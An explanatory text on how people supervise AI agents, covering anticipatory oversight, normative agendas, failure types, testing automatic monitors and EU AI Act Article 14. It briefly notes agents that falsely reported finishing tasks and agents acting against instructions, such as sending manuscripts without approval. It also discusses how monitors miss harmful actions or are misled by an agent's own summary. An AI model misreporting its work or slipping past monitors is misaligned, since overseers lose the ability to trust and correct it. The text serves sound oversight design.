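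The functions can also describe what a person is responsible for, whoever carries them out. Park and colleagues used this idea when they tagged the Reddit threads, counting a function performed by an agent only if the developer had deliberately arranged it. An agent that happened to check its own work didn't count. On this reading, an agent that proposes a plan helps with planning, and the developer is responsible for accepting the plan.

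The developer and the agent may depend on each other for information, but this responsibility belongs only to the developer. If the orders disappear, the shop's owner will want an explanation from the developer. Johnson and colleagues hope that machines will become more like teammates, with more equal give and take, though they accept that a machine needs some independence first. Someone must still decide which losses the shop can accept.

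The reply works well for deciding who is responsible, but less well for designing an agent. A designer who reads that the supervisor must monitor might build a better log. If the designer instead asks what the supervisor needs from the agent, the result might be an agent that warns the supervisor when the copying is late. The designer can combine the two approaches by asking, for each function, what the person and the agent need from each other to perform it.

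Treating the functions as responsibilities also means a developer could delegate all of them and still count as the supervisor. One developer on Reddit built a relay that passed messages between Claude and Codex, but it stopped and alerted him whenever something odd happened. Another had Claude write plans and Codex criticize them until the two agreed. The two models could agree on a plan that leaves out the accountant, and nobody would notice unless someone read it.

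## Should people supervise AI agents mainly before and after they act?

People can do most of their supervising before and after an agent acts, as long as they still approve the few irreversible actions. Developers already put much of their effort into planning and review. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that anyone in charge of an agent should shift their effort to these stages too. They call this anticipatory oversight because the person exercises control before the agent starts work. The main alternative is to have a second automatic system monitor the agent.

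### The argument step by step

Their example is an agent that handles correspondence for the leader of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It deals with dozens of items an hour. The argument goes like this:

1. An agent takes many small actions, and serious harm can build up from actions that each look reasonable.
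2. If a person approves every action, she loses the benefit of delegating.
3. If she watches only totals, she notices the harm too late or not at all.
4. A manager can convey what matters to a human assistant through training, shared habits and conversation. Nobody can rely on these with an AI agent, so the person has to state what matters beforehand, in a form the agent can use.
5. Supervision should therefore shift towards planning and teaching before the agent acts, and towards inspection and learning afterwards.

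Approving everything would clearly be self-defeating. If the agent handles 40 items an hour and the leader needs a minute to check each one, she spends 40 minutes of every hour checking. (The figures for this example are invented.)

The problem with totals is less obvious. In the example, students tend to ask for meetings at short notice, so they lose out to journalists and collaborators who booked earlier. The agent has a good reason for each refusal, but together the refusals cut students off from their supervisor. A week's requests might look like this:

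| Requests from | Received | Declined | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| All | 200 | 40 | 20% |

If the leader usually declines a fifth of all requests, the bottom row looks normal, but a separate count for students would reveal the problem. If she usually declines a fifth of their requests too, six refusals out of ten would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, so she could notice within two days. Totals therefore hide the problem only when she watches the wrong ones. To choose the right ones, she has to know beforehand that students matter, which is a reason to state that in advance.

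The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested in draft guidance that banks treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to The AZB's *FSB Calls for Stronger Human Oversight of Agentic AI in Financial Sector*, the board dropped this advice from the final version and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

During the run, a person can approve a few selected actions instead of approving everything or only watching totals. The argument would be too strong if it excluded this option. Baum and colleagues allow for it, and they present anticipatory oversight as a complement to monitoring and intervening.

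### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues call the advance statement of what matters a "normative agenda". The table applies its four kinds of content to the group leader's agent.

| Content | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and which aim comes first | Keep the diary workable, but put students before interviews |
| Authorization boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | Do not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group without approval |
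| Considerations | Which values to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Her duty to her students, confidentiality, the group's reputation |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must call a person | A second refusal to the same student |

The considerations are there because rules have exceptions. The leader might let the agent decline unexpected requests from the media, but one could come from an old collaborator who is also a journalist. An agent that has only the rule will turn him away, but it might recognize the exception if it also knows that the rule is meant to protect her time from strangers.

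Much of this comes with her roles, so she doesn't have to invent it all. As a supervisor she owes her students time, and as an employee she has to follow her institution's confidentiality policy. The agenda has to settle conflicts between roles, such as when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report.

To be more than a statement of intent, the agenda also needs something to put it into effect, such as training that makes the model respond to it, limits built into the agent's software, or outside controls like a restricted computing environment.

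After each period of work, the leader compares what the agent did with the agenda, then revises the agenda. In Sheridan's terms, she plans and teaches before the run and learns after it. During the run, she can still monitor and intervene in the cases the agenda specifies.

### Four kinds of failure

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which this can go wrong, and say who should answer for each.

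| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda leaves out or misstates something important | The leader never mentions her students | The leader |
| Translation | The system doesn't put the agenda into a form the agent can use | The software drops the exception for old collaborators | The provider, which developed the system |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't act on the agenda it has | It sends out a manuscript without approval | The provider |
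| Inspection | Nobody properly reads the agent's work against the agenda | The refusals to students stay unread in a log | The leader if she neglected it, or the provider if the log was unusable |

When the shop developer forgot the accountant, she caused a specification failure. If she had told the agent to keep the old table and it tried to delete the table anyway, that would be a translation or compliance failure. Translation and compliance failures look the same from outside because the agent doesn't follow the instruction in either case. She could tell them apart by checking whether the instruction was still in the text that reached the model.

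To "answer" for something here means to owe an explanation for it. Suppose a confidential draft leaks in a way nobody could have foreseen. The leader still owes the collaborator an explanation, because she chose to delegate and had the chance to take precautions. She may show that her agenda was sound, or admit a gap but have a good excuse. She deserves blame only if she can do neither. The provider may also owe a full explanation, but that doesn't reduce the leader's obligation.

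### Can an agenda cover cases nobody foresaw?

One short request to move a database left at least seven questions open, so an agenda for a whole job will have gaps too. Baum and colleagues reply that the agenda doesn't need to be complete. The leader writes down what she can, tries the draft on simulated cases, and improves it whenever an inspection reveals something she missed.

This reply works well when mistakes are frequent and easy to repair. The agent handles about 1,600 items in a 40-hour week, so a gap that matters once in 500 items will show up about three times a week. A student the agent refuses on Monday can still see the leader on Thursday, and the corrected agenda will cover thousands of later requests.

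It works much less well for rare jobs. Suppose a developer moves four databases a year, and one shop in five has someone like the accountant. The gap in her agenda will take 15 months on average to cause a failure, and she will learn about it only after that shop has been harmed.

An escalation trigger can help with unfamiliar cases, but only if something recognizes that they are unfamiliar. The agents that Trinh and colleagues tested often failed to ask about gaps in their instructions. Baum and colleagues themselves cite research by Kilov and colleagues in which language models did well on tidy moral examples but struggled to find the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones. An agent also can't tell from a student's request alone that it is the fifth one refused that week. The reply therefore holds for repetitive work, but new and rare cases remain poorly protected.

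### What if nobody can undo the action?

A supervisor who inspects the agent's work on Friday can't take back a manuscript it sent on Tuesday. Baum and colleagues don't treat this as a separate objection, but escalation triggers address it, since the agenda can require the agent to stop and ask before certain actions.

Such triggers need not take up much of the leader's time. If 6 of the week's 1,600 items involve sending a manuscript to someone outside the group, she has to approve only 0.4 per cent of the agent's work and can read each request carefully. The software around the model can also enforce this trigger, because it can detect an attachment and an outside address. A trigger such as "ask when you are unsure" is much less reliable because it depends on the agent's own judgment.

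Shi and DiFranzo recommend that an agent ask for approval just before an action that is hard to reverse or that affects other people. For an airline booking, they would show the exact itinerary, the final price, the travellers and any restrictions, because "shall I proceed?" doesn't give the person enough information to decide. For the manuscripts, the request should also state how many the agent has already sent out that week. Sending each one may be justified, but sending six may spread confidential work far more widely than the leader would accept.

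This answer works, but it does so by bringing back approval during the run. The leader may do nearly all her supervising before and after the agent acts, and still prevent the worst harm in the few minutes she spends on those six requests. The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers also want stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for uses of AI that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) describes their joint statement, issued in November.

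### Does an agenda create an illusion of control?

Baum and colleagues take seriously the objection that an organization could write an impressive agenda and file an inspection report every Friday, yet have almost no influence on what its agent does. They reply that an agenda with real reasons in it can be distinguished from a checklist written for regulators, that reading an agent's work is different from merely keeping records of it, and that the person in charge must answer for harm even if she completed all the paperwork. They accept that none of this prevents the illusion of supervision, and claim only that it makes the illusion detectable.

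Even that requires someone to look for it. Under their definition of control, an agent responds to a reason only if it would behave differently if the reason were different. This suggests a better test than reading the documents. The leader could run last week's 200 meeting requests through a copy of the agent twice, once with the line about students in the agenda and once without it. If the agent refuses 24 students both times, the line isn't controlling those decisions.

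Inspection also takes time. At ten seconds per item, reading a week's 1,600 items would take almost four and a half hours, so the leader needs software that groups them in useful ways. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a person without enough time or support will fail even if the system is well designed.

They conclude that people must be able to state the agenda as reasons and check the agent's work against it, and that revisions must reliably reach the agent. They doubt that present systems meet these conditions, partly because researchers testing live agents have found some that reported finishing a task when they hadn't. They think organizations should postpone any high-risk use that needs anticipatory oversight if the system can't support it. Their argument doesn't give an employer grounds to stop watching its agents.

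### Supervising an automatic monitor

The other answer is to keep monitoring agents as they act, but have a machine do it. One example is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. Boredom doesn't affect an automatic monitor, and it can check every line of a log.

The person then has to supervise the monitor, which involves the same five functions. She decides what it should catch, gives it rules, checks how well it works, overrides or replaces it when it goes wrong, and learns from what it misses. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many tasks and changes the system. An automatic monitor takes over much of the real-time work and leaves the person with more of the systemic work.

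Checking a monitor is difficult when harm is rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a week, of which 20 are harmful, and the monitor stops 18. If the supervisor reads 100 of the allowed actions at random, she has only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing either of the two it missed. She would learn much more by planting 50 harmful actions in a test environment. If the monitor misses 5 of them, she can estimate that it misses about a tenth of such actions, though she can plant only the kinds of harm she has thought of.

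A supervisor might add a second monitor. This helps a great deal if the two make unrelated mistakes, but very little if they miss mostly the same actions. Suppose each misses 100 of 1,000 harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will miss about 10 of the 100 that got past the first. If their mistakes are similar, it might miss 80. Testing each monitor separately would not reveal this difference, because each catches 90 per cent in both cases.

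Shi and DiFranzo explain that a monitor is likely to repeat the agent's mistakes if it uses the same model, background information, evidence and objective. Even a different model may be misled if it sees only the agent's summary. If the database agent reports "all orders copied", a monitor relying on that report will approve the work, while a simple program that counts the orders in both databases will find that 200 are missing. But the counting program can't determine whether the accountant still needs the old database. A useful second check needs evidence that is separate from the agent's and relevant to the possible harm.

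A monitor also needs to be able to stop the agent. One that scores each action afterwards may help the supervisor learn, but it won't save the old table. Shi and DiFranzo want public documents to specify who or what does the checking, what evidence the checker uses, how that differs from the agent's evidence, and what happens when a check fails. Only 4 of the 63 documents they examined clearly described an independent check. A single researcher did the main coding, so the exact count is uncertain.

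An automatic monitor and an agenda work better together, because the agenda can specify what the monitor should look for. But the agent and the monitor will both miss whatever the agenda leaves out, such as the accountant's report. Someone also has to notice if the monitor breaks down, a problem Bainbridge raised about automatic alarms in 1983.

### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI according to its risks, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, these include AI used in critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The shop's database agent and the group leader's secretary would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants normally would.

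The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what a system must enable its overseers to do. The AI Act doesn't use Sheridan's functions, but its requirements can be sorted under them.

| Function | What overseers must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Planning | Understand the system's capacities and limitations; decide not to use it in a particular situation |
| Teaching | Nothing specific |
| Monitoring | Watch its operation and detect anomalies; interpret its output correctly; remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much |
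| Intervening | Disregard, override or reverse its output; interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state |
| Learning | Nothing specific |

Article 14 thus focuses on monitoring and intervening, which Baum and colleagues consider the hardest functions to perform well with agents. The Act also touches on teaching in a recital, an explanatory passage before the articles. The recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for built-in limits that the system cannot override.

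The provider must make oversight possible. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, the organization using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. Oversight must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so an agent that acts alone on serious matters needs more oversight.

These rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety law. Most high-risk systems on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

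### Would supervision before and after the act satisfy it?

Supervising an agent only before and after it acts probably would not satisfy Article 14, but anticipatory oversight with a working stop button and well-chosen triggers might. The article requires that people can effectively oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". Baum and colleagues treat writing the agenda and inspecting the results as part of an agent's operation, so on their reading a Friday inspection can count. Overseers must also be able to watch and interrupt the system, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate, but the article doesn't require them to watch every moment.

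Suppose a manager writes the criteria on Monday for an agent that screens 500 job applications, and inspects the results on Friday. If the agent sends rejections as it goes, hundreds of people may have received one before she finds that it misread a criterion, and some may have accepted other jobs. If the software instead holds every rejection until she has inspected the results, and lets her follow the work and stop it at any time, she can override a decision before it does harm. The second arrangement would give the employer a much better case for compliance, although her inspection would then be an approval before the action that matters, which is sending the rejections.

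Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14 by matching its parts to the article's requirements. For instance, reading the agent's work against the agenda corresponds to monitoring, and being able to revise the agenda helps with overriding and stopping. The second match is weak. Revising the agenda on Friday doesn't stop an agent on Tuesday, so the outside controls and triggers have to do that. Baum and colleagues also don't match anything to the requirement about over-relying on a system, and a manager who has found nothing wrong for twenty Fridays may well start to skim the work.

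An automatic monitor could help people detect anomalies, but it couldn't satisfy Article 14 by itself either, since the article requires oversight by "natural persons", meaning human beings. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example from a camera image, the article also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, a check that no agenda or later inspection could replace. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.
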